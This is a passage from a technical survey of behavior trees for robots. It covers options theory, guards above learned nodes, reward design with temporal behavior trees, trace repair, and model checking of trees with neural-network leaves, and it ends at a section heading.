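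Preemption doesn't fit this definition. Suppose *Move to goal* is running in the warehouse when the forklift comes too close. The action has neither succeeded nor failed, so by its own rule it continues. But the next tick stops at *Safe from forklift*, and *Move to goal* ends at once for a reason that isn't in its definition.

The missing part is the influence region Iᵢ, the set of states in which a tick can reach node i. The ending rule should be

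β(x) = 1 if node i returns Success or Failure in x, or if x is outside Iᵢ; otherwise β(x) = 0.

A leaf's option therefore continues exactly as long as the state is in the leaf's operating region. If the option can also start only there, the two descriptions match. The operating regions don't overlap, and together they cover every state in which the tree is running, so exactly one option is available at each step and it issues the same command as the tree. Sutton and colleagues allow this ending rule, since theirs can depend on anything in the state. The theorem still holds with the different ending rule, at least for trees whose choices depend only on the present state.

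The proof also needs two corrections. A single-command option lasts exactly one time step, but *Move to goal* may run for hundreds. And a condition issues no command, so it has to become part of the rules for starting and ending the actions.

Sutton and colleagues allow an option to use everything that has happened since it started, but nothing earlier. A drone policy that keeps its memory through an interruption breaks this rule when it resumes, unless the designer counts the memory as part of the state.

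The ending rule also matters for training. When an option has run for τ steps, Q-learning uses

Q(s, o) ← (1 − α)Q(s, o) + α[r + γ^τ max Q(s′, o′)].

Suppose a branch runs for 5 steps, a guard takes over for 20, and the learning node then chooses again. If the update stops after 5 steps, it uses the values of a state in which the node never makes a choice, so nothing ever corrects them. Counting all 25 steps, with the rewards collected during them, avoids this and makes the branch's learned value reflect the delay it caused.

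Pereira and Engel write that prioritized behaviors can interrupt their nodes "without problem", and they cite the theory of options for this, but interruption in that theory works differently. Under the rule given in a University of Toronto lecture, the agent drops an option when continuing is worth less than choosing again, and a theorem guarantees that this never lowers the expected return. Sutton, Singh and colleagues, in *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, apply the idea to robots that already have a set of controllers. A guard interrupts regardless of the values, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and the interruption may well lower the return.

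### When priority depends on estimated value

In one of Pereira and Engel's examples, a learning node chooses whether an animal finds food, eats, rests, hides or runs from predators. By their definition, an animal that starts resting keeps resting until it has finished, even if a predator appears. Letting the node choose again on every tick would remove this delay, but the animal would still flee only if fleeing had the highest Q-value.

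This can go wrong even with accurate values. Suppose a learning node chooses between *Deliver* and *Move away* whenever a forklift is nearby. A delivery earns 10. One time in 200, the forklift turns into the robot's path and they collide, for a penalty of 1,000. Moving away is safe but delays the delivery by 100 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, and leaving aside the time that the delivery itself takes:

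Q(*Deliver*) = 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 4.95

Q(*Move away*) = 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 10 ≈ 3.66

The node chooses *Deliver*. If the robot meets a forklift 50 times a day, it will have a collision about every four days, and this behavior is optimal under its reward.

A larger penalty is only a partial fix. At 2,000, Q(*Deliver*) falls to −0.05 and the robot moves away. But if the forklift drivers then become more careful and the risk drops to one in 500, Q(*Deliver*) rises to 5.98 and the robot stops giving way. The robot also learns about the penalty only by colliding. Until its first collision, it estimates *Deliver* at 10, however large the penalty is, and it has a 61% chance of completing its first 100 deliveries near a forklift without one. Random exploration adds to the risk. With two children and a random choice 30% of the time, the node picks the wrong child 15% of the time even after it has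 learned the right values.

The remedy is to move the guard above the learning node:

```
Sequence
├─ Fallback
│  ├─ Safe from forklift?
│  └─ Move away
└─ Learned choice
   ├─ Deliver
   ├─ Recharge
   └─ Sort returns
```

While *Safe from forklift?* returns Failure, the learning node gets no tick, so neither its Q-values nor its exploration can affect what the robot does. If the first subtree is safeguarding and the robot's steps are short enough, the lemma on safety for a Sequence applies, whatever the node has learned. The robot now gives way every time, which lowers its expected return per encounter from 4.95 to 3.66. A designer uses a guard because the penalty and the risk are probably not exactly right; if they were, always giving way would be a mistake.

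Some Fallbacks are unsuitable for reordering, even below a guard. In the warehouse tree, *Move to item* has no condition of its own because it comes last. If a learned order put it first, it would return Running on every tick and the robot would never grasp anything. The gaits are better suited to reordering because each is an alternative to the others. A node that chooses again on every tick can also oscillate between children with similar values.

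Parr and Russell's *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* describes an early version of this division of labor, in which a programmer writes only part of a controller and learning settles the choices left open. Rietz and colleagues' more recent warehouse robot is more cautious, because its tree does all the switching and only the controllers are learned.

### Choosing between defenses in a computer network

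The group that developed the reward trees described earlier has applied behavior trees to computer security. In 2024 and 2025 it used them to switch between learned defense policies when an attacker changed its behavior. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) instead uses a tree for a simulated attacker. The tree gives the policy its reward and the current stage of the attack, but doesn't choose the attacker's actions.

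The study uses a standard benchmark that simulates a company network with three parts. The attacker starts on an employee's computer and tries to disrupt a critical server. The study adds two actions. One floods a machine with traffic, and the other breaks into a machine with a 10% chance of detection instead of 95%. The tree is a Sequence of stages: flood at least three machines as a diversion, break into the company's main servers, break into the critical server, and keep disrupting it.

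There were two defenders. CardiffUni, which won the benchmark's competition, has one policy for each of the two standard attackers and a hand-written rule for choosing between them. KEEP is a single policy. The table shows the share of time steps in which the attacker disrupted the critical server, averaged over 1,000 episodes:

| Defender | Attacker's actions | Original reward | Tree as reward | Tree as reward, policy knows the stage |
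|---|---|---|---|---|
| CardiffUni | Original | 3% | 65% | 66% |
| CardiffUni | With both additions | 24% | 73% | 67% |
| KEEP | Original | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KEEP | With both additions | 15% | 60% | 63% |

The two standard attackers never succeeded against either defender. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Knowing the stage sped up training on average but made little difference to the final attackers, which were the best of four training runs.

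The first row is the most interesting for the choice between branches, because an attacker with no new actions could defeat CardiffUni but not KEEP. A rule that picks one of two specialized policies may have nothing suitable for a third kind of attacker, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the rule from that of the policies. Potteiger and colleagues also didn't retrain CardiffUni, because their method would have needed major changes to work with the rule.

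KEEP was retrained against the learned attacker and the two standard ones together. With both new actions available, the learned attacker's success fell from 63% to 0%, and KEEP did only slightly worse against the standard attackers than before. But the test used the same learned attacker as the training. Nobody trained a new attacker against the retrained KEEP, which would be a harder test.

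## Using the tree to score behavior instead of running it

In the computer-network study, the tree rewarded the attacker's progress but did not choose its actions. A tree used this way needs no controllers. Temporal behavior trees, for example, only evaluate recorded runs. *Temporal Behavior Trees* (Schirmer, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduced them as a complement to the trees that run a robot.

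The formulas at the leaves are in signal temporal logic, which gives every proposition a margin as well as a truth value. If *At goal* means "within 1 meter of the goal", its margin is 1 minus the distance in meters, so it is positive inside the goal area and negative outside. A few rules combine the margins into a robustness score for the whole run:

- "eventually p" gets the highest margin that p has in any state, and "always p" gets the lowest;
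- "p and q" gets the lower of the two scores;
- a Sequence cuts the run in two, scores each part with its own child, and takes the lower score, with the cut placed so that the result is as high as possible;
- a Fallback gets the highest score that any child reaches on any final stretch of the run;
- a Parallel node that requires M children gets the M-th highest of its children's scores.

For a run of N states, the rule for a Sequence is

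ρ = max over k of min[ρ₁(states 1 to k), ρ₂(states k + 1 to N)].

A run satisfies the tree if its score is zero or more. (This has nothing to do with the robustness of a tree, which is about how many starting states it succeeds from.)

### Scoring a dropped item

Suppose the warehouse robot has the item if the item is at least 0.2 meters above the floor. The robot picks it up, drops it on the way, and arrives at the goal with nothing:

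| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of item (m) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Margin of *Have item* | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Distance to goal (m) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Margin of *At goal* | −4 | −4 | −3 | −1.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

The task is a Sequence of "eventually have the item" and "eventually be at the goal". With a cut after state 1, the first part scores −0.2. With a cut after state 3, the first part scores 0.4 and the second 0.5. The lower of these, 0.4, is the run's score because no other cut does better. States after the cut can't affect the first part, so the run satisfies the tree even though a running tree would have sent the robot back in state 5.

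To fix this, the second leaf has to be "eventually be at the goal with the item". The lower of the two margins then never rises above −0.2, and the run fails. Changing the leaf to "have the item until at the goal" doesn't work, because the cut can also come after state 5. The second part is then state 6 alone, where the robot is already at the goal and "until" requires nothing more, so the score is still 0.4.

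A Fallback has a similar problem. When it is used to score a run, the order of its children doesn't matter, and a child can be checked against only the end of the run. "Always safe from the forklift" under a Fallback is therefore true of any run that is safe in its last state. A safety rule should go in a Parallel node at the top of the tree, where it covers the entire run. Schirmer and colleagues do this when they add obstacle avoidance to a tree for landing a drone on a ship.

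Computing the score also gives the best cuts, which show what part of the run each subtree was responsible for. Schirmer and colleagues applied this to the flights of 13 people, who each tried 25 times to fly a simulated drone through six waypoints. Most people managed the first stage, but very few managed the second, which had an obstacle right beside the waypoint. People consistently failed the last stage. The computation can be slow, since its time may grow with the cube of the run's length.

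### Turning the score into a reward

A return status tells a policy only whether it succeeded, while a robustness score also tells it by how much. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner use this in a method called TBTCL, for Temporal Behavior Tree Centric Learning. After each step they score the run so far, which gives Φₜ, and reward the change:

rₜ = α(γΦₜ − Φₜ₋₁),

where α sets the scale and γ is a discount. In the first version of the warehouse example, the scores after each state are 0, −4, −3, −1.5, −0.2 and 0.4. (The first is 0 by convention, because a single state can't be cut in two.) With α = γ = 1, the rewards are −4, 1, 1.5, 1.3 and 0.6.

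The robot earns 1.3 on the step in which it drops the item, because it also gets closer to the goal. Picking the item up earns it nothing extra until the last step. A robot that drove the same route without touching the item would get the same rewards until the last step, when it would get 0 instead of 0.6. The lowest margin determines the score and hides progress on everything else. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this the shadowing problem. They looked for a better rule for "and", but proved that no rule can be smooth everywhere if its sign is always right and combining equal scores always gives that same score.

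Krsmanović and Finkbeiner add two terms to the reward. One gives extra reward for progress on each child of a Parallel node, then subtracts it at the end of the run. The other is for safety. Suppose the robot has to stay 5 meters from the forklift and comes within 3. "Always" now scores −2 and can't recover, so the robot loses nothing more by staying 4 meters away. The safety term lowers the reward at each further step in proportion to how far the robot is inside the limit.

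Most of the rewards cancel when added up. In the example they sum to 0.4, which is the final score. In general, the return from a run is

G = U − c, with U = αγᴺΦ_N + S,

where N is now the number of steps, S is the total safety penalty and c depends only on the starting state. The policy can't change c, so the highest average return also means the highest average U.

Since U is never positive for a run that violates the tree, this gives a bound on the probability of success:

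P(success) ≥ (average U) / (highest possible U).

If the highest possible value is 1, a policy that averages 0.9 succeeds at least 90% of the time. In a deterministic environment where success is possible from every start, a policy with the highest return always succeeds.

### When the better score fails more often

With chance involved, the highest average score may belong to a policy that fails more often, as Krsmanović and Finkbeiner point out. Suppose one policy stops exactly at the goal in 90% of runs, for a margin of 1.0, and 5 centimeters outside the goal area in the rest. Its average score is

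0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × (−0.05) = 0.895.

A second policy always stops half a meter from the goal. It always succeeds but scores only 0.5, so training favors the first policy. The bound is correct for both policies, but it guarantees only a 50% success rate for the second.

Researchers have known for some time that these are two different goals. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (2015) argued that, in its setting, the policy with the highest expected score also had the highest probability of success. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues treated them as separate problems in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016), with one reward based only on whether a run succeeds and another based on the margin. A designer can also cap the score. With a cap of 0.5, the first policy above averages 0.445 and the second still gets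 0.5.

The return identity requires the learning algorithm to use the same discount as the reward formula, but in their experiments Krsmanović and Finkbeiner used 0.995 in the algorithm and 1 in the formula. When they set both to 0.995, success on their hardest task fell from 64% to zero. The bound still holds for an undiscounted return measured in test runs, but the successful policies were not trained to maximize exactly that return.

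### Training on one subtree at a time

Every subtree of a temporal behavior tree can score a run on its own, so TBTCL also uses the tree as a curriculum. A single policy trains on one leaf at a time and moves on when its average score over the last 80 episodes exceeds 0.05 or its success rate reaches 80%. A Parallel node adds a stage in which the policy has to satisfy the node's children together. A Sequence sets the order of the stages but adds no joint stage, so in the warehouse the robot would first learn to pick up the item, then to reach the goal, and would practice the two together only in the final phase, which trains on the whole tree.

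If training stalls in that phase, TBTCL finds the leaf that most often has the lowest score and trains on it for up to 30 episodes.

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner tested six tasks, four on a grid and two with a point that accelerates across a plane. They trained each method with 20 random seeds. The table shows the average share of test runs that satisfied the specification:

| Task | TBTCL | Robustness reward, no curriculum | Reward from an automaton | Reward only for success |
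|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: reach a cell | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grid: red, then blue | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Grid: red, then blue, three times | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Grid: reach a cell, avoid obstacles | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Plane: reach a point | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Plane: reach a point, avoid hazards | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

On four of the six tasks, an ordinary robustness reward did just as well. On the grid with obstacles, the difference between 0.85 and 0.74 could be chance, since the standard errors are 0.06 and 0.08. The result on the plane with hazards, 0.64 against 0.00, is much clearer, but only part of it comes from the curriculum. The success rate there was 0.37 with the safety term but no curriculum, and zero with the curriculum but no safety term. An engineer could add a similar safety penalty to an ordinary robustness reward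 without using a tree.

The term for Parallel nodes did not affect these results, because Krsmanović and Finkbeiner switched it off wherever a child was a safety rule. The only two tasks with a Parallel node, the ones with obstacles or hazards, both had such a rule. With the term on, their success rates were slightly higher, at 0.89 and 0.70, but the differences were within the margin of error.

The success rate averaged 0.64 but also varied widely between seeds. Eight of the 20 policies succeeded in at least 90% of their test runs, and two never succeeded. Segment scores showed that avoiding the hazard was the most common weak point, found in 12 seeds. The extra training for weak leaves can't address this directly because it skips safety rules. Without that training, the success rate was 0.60.

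### Moving a token through the tree

A robustness score needs a sensible margin for every proposition, which is hard to define for something like "the door is unlocked". *A Reward-Petri-Net Interpretation of Temporal Behavior Trees* (Schmeil, Waxenegger-Wilfing and Schirmer, 2026) uses only true and false. It turns the tree into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places. A token sits at each active leaf. When the leaf's formula becomes true, the token moves on and the agent gets a reward. Several tokens can move at once, so the net can track parallel subtasks without listing every combination of finished and unfinished ones.

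The designer decides how to divide the reward. In one example, the agent can either reach a, or reach b and stay there. Reaching a earns 1, reaching b earns 0.75, and staying there earns 0.25.

If a formula becomes impossible to satisfy, the agent receives a penalty and the leaf restarts. Schmeil and colleagues point out that a token can therefore reach the end even though the run violates the tree. They prove that the net and the tree agree when no leaf fails this way.

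The dropped item shows how this differs from both scoring and running. The token leaves "eventually have the item" in state 2, as soon as the robot lifts the item, even if a later cut would be more favorable. If the next leaf is "have the item until at the goal", it fails in state 5 and the agent receives the penalty. Only this leaf restarts, not the one for picking up the item. In state 6 the robot is at the goal, so the restarted leaf succeeds and the agent receives the reward without having the item.

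Schmeil and colleagues use a leaf of the same form, "hold the key until facing the door", in a set of grid worlds with locked doors. The leaf does less harm there because the door won't open without the key. The penalty in their experiments was 1% of the leaf's reward. They also subtracted reward at every step so that the agent wouldn't avoid penalties by doing nothing.

Over five runs per setting, agents with rewards from the net learned to solve mazes that the same algorithm failed to solve with the standard reward. Part of the benefit came from memory, since agents that could observe the token positions but got a reward only at the end also sometimes learned, though much less reliably. Giving later leaves more of the reward helped slightly in the hardest mazes.

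### Repairing a bad demonstration

The tree can also be used with a recording of a failed run to work out what should have happened. *Trace Repair for Temporal Behavior Trees* (Schirmer, Schitz and colleagues, 2025) looks for a run that satisfies the tree, that the robot could physically carry out, and that is as close as possible to the recorded one. If the tree requires the robot to be at the goal with the item, the closest repair of the six-state run has the item exactly 0.2 meters above the floor in state 6. The earlier heights change only as much as the arm's limits require.

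Such a repair barely succeeds, with a score of 0. The designer can ask for a higher score as well as a small change. In a search task, asking for both kept the repaired path farther from a forbidden area but increased the computation time from 6 to 21 seconds.

An exact search considers every way of cutting the run, which is too slow for long recordings. One shortcut repairs only the segments that fail, and widens the search if that isn't enough. Another finds the moment when the run came closest to meeting a requirement and makes the repaired run meet it then. With the second shortcut, Schirmer and colleagues repaired a recording of more than 25,000 states from a ship landing in under ten minutes, while the exact method ran out of memory.

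In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair*, Puranic, Baras and colleagues (2026) use repaired demonstrations to train policies. They collect all the positions from 50 repaired demonstrations and give the policy extra reward for moving closer to the nearest position. The extra reward is a difference between successive values, like the main term in TBTCL, so it doesn't change which policy is best. The repairs need an approximate model of how the robot moves, but the learned policy can run on a robot that steers differently.

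They compared this with a reward designed by experts, on simulated robots that had to reach their goals and avoid obstacles. With one robot, the two methods did about equally well. With two robots, both always reached the goals, but the policy trained with repaired runs had a 47% lower cost from touching obstacles. That cost was still above zero, and the tree forbids collisions, so some runs counted as successes presumably violated the tree.

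Puranic and colleagues acknowledge that the obstacles moved between episodes, so a safe position in one demonstration could be inside an obstacle in a later episode. The collected positions also don't record the order of events. This didn't matter in their tests, where the trees had no Sequence. In the warehouse, however, the extra reward would draw the robot along the route to the goal whether or not it had picked up the item.

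## Model checking behavior trees, with and without neural networks

A temporal behavior tree scores one recorded run at a time, so good scores on past runs don't rule out a failure in the next one. Model checking covers every possible run, but only in a simplified model of the robot and its surroundings. An engineer supplies a finite-state model and a property written in temporal logic. A program called a model checker then either proves that every run of the model has the property or returns a counterexample, which is a run that lacks it.

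A counterexample to "the robot never hits a shelf" is a run that ends in a collision. Showing that the robot fails to deliver takes an endless run, because after any finite run it might still deliver later. An endless run through finitely many states must eventually repeat one, so the model checker can look for a loop in which the robot delivers nothing.

### Three properties of the warehouse tree

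The warehouse tree has five different conditions, each true or false, which gives a model with 32 states. Suppose that whichever action is running can change these conditions in any way between ticks, and so can the forklift. This is the most cautious model of a learned action, because it includes everything a policy could do. In linear temporal logic (LTL), G means "always", F "eventually" and X "at the next tick":

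| Property | Formula | If actions can do anything |
|---|---|---|
| Guard priority | G(not safe → no action gets a tick) | Holds |
| No release away from the goal | G(have item and not at goal → X have item) | Fails |
| Eventual delivery | F(item placed) | Fails |

Guard priority follows from the definition of a Sequence alone, so it holds in all 16 states where *Safe from forklift* is false.

The counterexample to the second property has two states. In the first, the robot is carrying the item down an aisle. In the second, after *Move to goal* runs, the item is on the floor. Even if an engineer assumes that *Move to goal* never drops the item, the property fails, because the emergency stop might switch off the suction or a person might take the item. The property holds once the model also excludes those two events. Without any assumptions, the tree guarantees only that *Place* never gets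 a tick when the robot is away from the goal.

The simplest counterexample to eventual delivery is a single state in which *Move to item* returns Running forever. If the engineer assumes that any action that keeps running eventually achieves its postcondition, the model checker instead finds the familiar loop of grasping and dropping the item, because *Move to goal* never runs long enough to break the assumption. Proving delivery also requires assuming that each action preserves earlier progress and that the forklift stays away, since an emergency stop ends the run. These assumptions are finite versions of the convergence theorem's premises. Unlike the theorem, the proof gives no time limit unless the model also counts ticks.

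Computation tree logic (CTL) can also express what remains possible. In their 2026 paper on BehaVerify, Serbinowska and colleagues give the example of a drone that moves in an arbitrary direction on each tick. It could fly north and south forever without reaching its goal, but the goal remains reachable from every state.

The second kind of property, that some good run exists, is misleading for a learned action. If the model lets the action do anything, delivery remains possible whenever the tree is running, even though the trained policy may never deliver. A proof about all runs of the model also holds for the robot, because the robot's runs are among them, but a proof that a good run exists does not carry over, because the robot may never produce that run.

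### From formulas to tools

*A Framework for Formal Verification of Behavior Trees With Linear Temporal Logic* (Biggar and Zamani, 2020) expresses the tree as an LTL formula. The tree is correct if no run can satisfy this formula and violate the specification. Biggar and Zamani also proved that engineers can verify changes to subtrees separately. *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification* (Biggar, Zamani and Shames, 2020) extends this to a wider class of controllers. Replacing a whole module (a subtree, in a behavior tree) has no wider effects than replacing a single action. The paper's example, a solar-powered drone, starts from given models of what each action does, so somebody has to supply such a model for a learned action.

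The 2020 method handles only true-or-false variables. In 2022 Serbinowska and colleagues introduced BehaVerify, which translates trees from the Python library PyTrees into input for nuXmv, an existing model checker. The translation is automatic for the standard control nodes.

Many trees also have a blackboard, a shared memory that their nodes can read and write. *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees* (Serbinowska, Robinette and colleagues, 2024) formally defines such trees. A model checker can in principle search every state if the blackboard can hold only finitely many values. If it can hold integers of any size, the tree is as powerful as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so no program can decide every question about it. BehaVerify mostly works with bounded ranges, such as whole numbers from 0 to 19.

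Other groups translate trees into different formal languages. *Enabling Behaviour Tree Verification via a Translation to BIP* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) turns each node into an automaton. *BT2Automata* (Matheu, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) also uses automata, but to construct controllers.

BT2Fiacre, the tool in *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics*, can run a robot with almost the same model that it verifies. During verification, a condition may return Success or Failure, and an action may return Success, Failure or Running. On the robot, calls to real code determine the status. Using almost the same model for both reduces the risk that the running tree behaves differently from the verified one, which can happen because behavior tree libraries implement basic nodes differently. For example, a PyTrees Sequence rechecks its earlier children on every tick, but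 the ordinary Sequence in BT2Fiacre resumes at the child that was running.

The tools have found mistakes in small trees. In an example from Biggar and Zamani, a Mars rover unfolds its solar panels to charge its battery and should hibernate in a storm. Three later tools found that charging a low battery can take priority over hibernating, so a storm can hit the rover while its panels are unfolded.

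### One tick as one transition

The main obstacle is the number of states. BT2Fiacre took 76 minutes to build the 49 million states of a drone mission, and about 96 minutes for the 172 million states of a tree from the navigation software Nav2.

Part of this growth comes from how the model represents a tick. A simple encoding uses one step for each visit to a node, so the model needs variables for the current position in the tree and the status of every leaf. When the warehouse robot is carrying the item toward the goal, a tick takes 19 steps to visit nodes, counting each return to a parent, and one more to update the surroundings.

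BehaVerify's encoding, which Serbinowska and colleagues call fastforwarding, turns the whole tick into one transition. This is possible because a tick contains no loops. Each node runs at most once, in an order that the tree fixes, so the tool can calculate every status from the values at the start of the tick. For example, *Move to goal* gets a tick exactly when

safe and not placed and have item and not at goal.

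The tool writes this as a definition and doesn't store it. If a node changes a blackboard variable partway through a tick, the tool keeps a separate version for each stage. Later versions often take no storage either. For example, if a node adds 1 to x, the tool uses x + 1 from that point on. Where a node makes an arbitrary choice, the transition branches, so the encoding doesn't lose any behavior.

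Earlier evidence for the encoding came from a comparison with another tool, MoVe4BT. BehaVerify was about a hundred times faster on trees of 50 to 20,000 nodes, but the tools differ in other ways too. Serbinowska and colleagues have now run both encodings inside BehaVerify, with a limit of five minutes. The times are in seconds:

| Nodes in tree | CTL, one step per tick | CTL, one step per visit | LTL, one step per tick | LTL, one step per visit |
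|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 3.54 |
| 135 | 0.06 | 4.62 | 1.31 | 35.49 |
| 263 | 0.11 | 53.03 | 4.27 | Over 300 |
| 2,055 | 2.24 | Over 300 | 153.65 | Over 300 |

Both encodings gave the same verdict wherever the slower one finished, so the encoding itself makes a large difference. But the benchmark is also easy because its tree has only a counter and one true-or-false variable, and even the largest version has just 8,200 states. Under this encoding, the number of states depends on the variables, not the nodes. A drone tree with a little over 30 nodes has about 7.5 million reachable states because its model includes a position in three dimensions. A large tree with few variables is therefore easier to check than a small tree with a detailed model of its surroundings.

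### A critical battery that the tree ignores

That drone tree comes from BT2Fiacre's own examples. Its battery can be good, low or critical. The relevant part, slightly simplified, is:

```
Sequence with memory
├─ Fallback: Battery not critical?, Land
└─ Fallback: Battery good?, Fly to charging station
```

The paper on BT2Fiacre reports a proof that the drone attempts to land if the battery is critical. Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt the tree in BehaVerify and found a run in which the drone doesn't. When the battery is low, the first Fallback succeeds and the drone starts flying to the charging station. On the next tick, the Sequence resumes at its second child, where the flight is still running. If the battery has become critical in the meantime, the tree skips the battery check and doesn't tick *Land*, so the drone keeps flying.

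The two results are compatible because they concern different properties. BT2Fiacre's formula applies only when the node that measures the battery has just finished with the value "critical", so it doesn't cover ticks in which that node never runs. BehaVerify's formula applies to every tick in which the main part of the tree is active. The rebuilt tree isn't an exact copy because the tools treat some nodes differently. Even so, Serbinowska and colleagues attribute the flaw to the tree itself and think BT2Fiacre could also find it, given enough time and memory.

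The warehouse tree would have the same flaw if its root were a Sequence with memory. Once *Safe from forklift* had succeeded, the tree would not check it again until the running action finished. Guard priority therefore requires a Sequence without memory, even though it was the only property that needed no assumption about the actions.

Speed helped expose the flaw, because an engineer can check more properties when each check is fast. BehaVerify proved a limit on the drone's height in 87 seconds on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. BT2Fiacre didn't finish within five minutes on the same computer, though it had earlier proved the limit on a server with 256 gigabytes. BehaVerify took half a second on a version of the tree without memory nodes.

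### Adding a neural network

So far the model has treated a learned action as a black box. *Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification* (Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez et al., 2025) instead includes the trained network in the model. A neuro-symbolic behavior tree has at least one leaf that uses a neural network, either to determine the leaf's status or to set a variable such as the direction of flight.

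One method is to run the network on every possible input in advance and store the outputs in a table. The model checker then uses the table instead of analyzing the network. This gives exact results, but every input must be a whole number from a limited range.

The other method encodes the network's layers as formulas. Each hidden neuron in these networks adds a constant to the weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. The 2025 version does the arithmetic with a fixed number of binary digits, and the user must choose enough to prevent overflow. The current tool can also use real numbers.

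The table was far faster in tests where a network steered a drone around obstacles to a target on a small grid. For a network with 300 neurons, proving that the drone never enters an obstacle took 0.07 seconds with the table and about 153 seconds with the encoded layers. A larger network slows the proof with the encoded layers, but not with the table once it has been built.

On a larger grid, the drone and its target could be in 6.25 million combinations of positions. The tool proved in 29.32 seconds that the drone never enters an obstacle. Serbinowska and colleagues also tried to prove that the drone always reaches its target eventually, unless the target is inside an obstacle, but stopped the attempt after an hour. This second proof requires ruling out every loop that avoids the target, which is harder than checking that no reachable state puts the drone in an obstacle.

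In 2026 they repeated the test with two networks on a 10-by-10 grid with 22 obstacles. The first network gave the right answer for all its training data, and the second for 99.95%. The tool proved that neither network ever steers the drone into an obstacle. The first network also always brought the drone to its target, but with the second, the drone could stop permanently before reaching it.

Even an error rate of one in 2,000 can leave the drone stuck, because these errors don't average out over time. If the network wrongly chooses "stay" in some square, the drone is in the same square on the next tick, so the network receives the same input and chooses "stay" again. A single error like this on the route is enough to stop the drone, and an accuracy figure doesn't show where the errors are.

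### Five networks for avoiding a collision

The other main example in the 2025 paper is a simplified version of ACAS Xu, a system that advises pilots of unmanned aircraft how to avoid a collision. It gives one of five advisories: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to either side. The original uses 45 neural networks. The simplified version assumes that both aircraft fly at the same height, which leaves five networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and takes as input the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

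The first test covered only a small region of these inputs, with the aircraft about 100,000 feet apart. (The paper gives the lowest distance as 9,975 feet, but its count of 16,524 inputs fits only 99,975.) The tool proved five properties there, one for each previous advisory. The next advisory is a weak left turn if the previous one was no turn or a left turn of either strength, and a weak right turn if it was a right turn of either strength.

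Building and checking the model took about five seconds with 16,524 inputs and 33 seconds with 109,989. With 456,775 inputs, building the model alone took almost two minutes, and Serbinowska and colleagues stopped the check after ten more minutes. This is odd, because the large grid had many more inputs. They suspect that the five separate tables make the search harder because they all affect the same variable.

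The second test simulated the flight itself. The tool took about 50 seconds to prove that the distance between the aircraft is at least 200 at every check. But the model checks the distance only every six seconds. At 500 and 700 feet per second, two aircraft flying straight at each other would close 7,200 feet in that time, so they could collide and separate again between checks. The limit of 200 is also low. If it is in feet, like the other distances in the paper, it is well below the 500 feet of horizontal separation that defines a near collision. The model also rounds positions heavily and lets aircraft change direction instantly. Serbinowska and colleagues say the model can't support a claim that ACAS Xu is correct, and offer it as a demonstration of the method.

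### From the model to the robot

A table method couldn't handle the warehouse policies because Rietz and colleagues' robot observes 37 numbers. Even with only ten possible values for each, the table would need 10³⁷ rows. Encoding the neural network's layers avoids the table, but this was already slow for a few hundred neurons, and attempts to use real numbers in the 2025 work performed very poorly.

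Rounding the inputs also leaves gaps. If the table has entries for distances of 3 and 4 meters, it doesn't show what the network does at 3.4 meters. An engineer can close this gap by rounding the readings on the robot in the same way, so that the network only receives inputs from the table. The network then has less information, and the model of the surroundings must allow for every real position that rounds to the same value.

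The proof depends on that model as much as on the network. In the grid world, the drone moves exactly one square at a time and always has its true position. A gust of wind that carries it two squares, or a sensor error of one square, could put it inside an obstacle without contradicting the proof. The networks also learned their routes for one arrangement of obstacles. If someone moves a shelf, the engineer needs a new model and probably a new network.

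BehaVerify assumes that nodes run instantly and that the world doesn't change during a tick, so in the model, the *Safe from forklift* check and the command that follows it happen at the same moment. On a robot with a slow network, the forklift can move between the check and the command, so the guard's threshold has to include the distance it can cover in that time.

BT2Fiacre can give every node a duration of one time unit. With this setting, it proved that a critical battery reading leads to a landing attempt within two time units. The proof accounts for the order and number of delays, but their real length must be measured. It also covers only the attempt to land, since whether the drone reaches the ground depends on the landing action.

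### After retraining

Retraining a network may change any of its answers. A proof from a table applies only to the network that produced the table, and the two networks on the 10-by-10 grid show that a small difference can change the verdict. After retraining, the engineer therefore has to build a new table and run the check again, even if the new network is more accurate. On that grid this takes about ten seconds for a perfect network, so the engineer could do it after every training run. If the policy keeps learning while the robot works, each update would make the last proof out of date. The robot would then have to keep using the last verified version until the tool had checked the new one, or rely on a monitor or shield while it runs.

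Proofs that treat the action as a black box remain valid longer. When the policy changes, guard priority needs no new check. For the other two warehouse properties, the engineer has to show that the new policy still meets the assumptions, but doesn't have to verify the rest of the tree again. Serbinowska and colleagues suggest a similar division of work, in which a specialized verifier proves what a network does for a given range of inputs and the model checker uses only that result.

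Some assumptions don't have to depend on the network. If *Move to goal* must never switch off the suction, a few lines of code can remove that command from its choices while it runs, and this will still work after retraining. The robot could still knock the item off against a shelf, so the assumption that it keeps hold of the item would need evidence about the policy.

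## Calculating the probability and time of success

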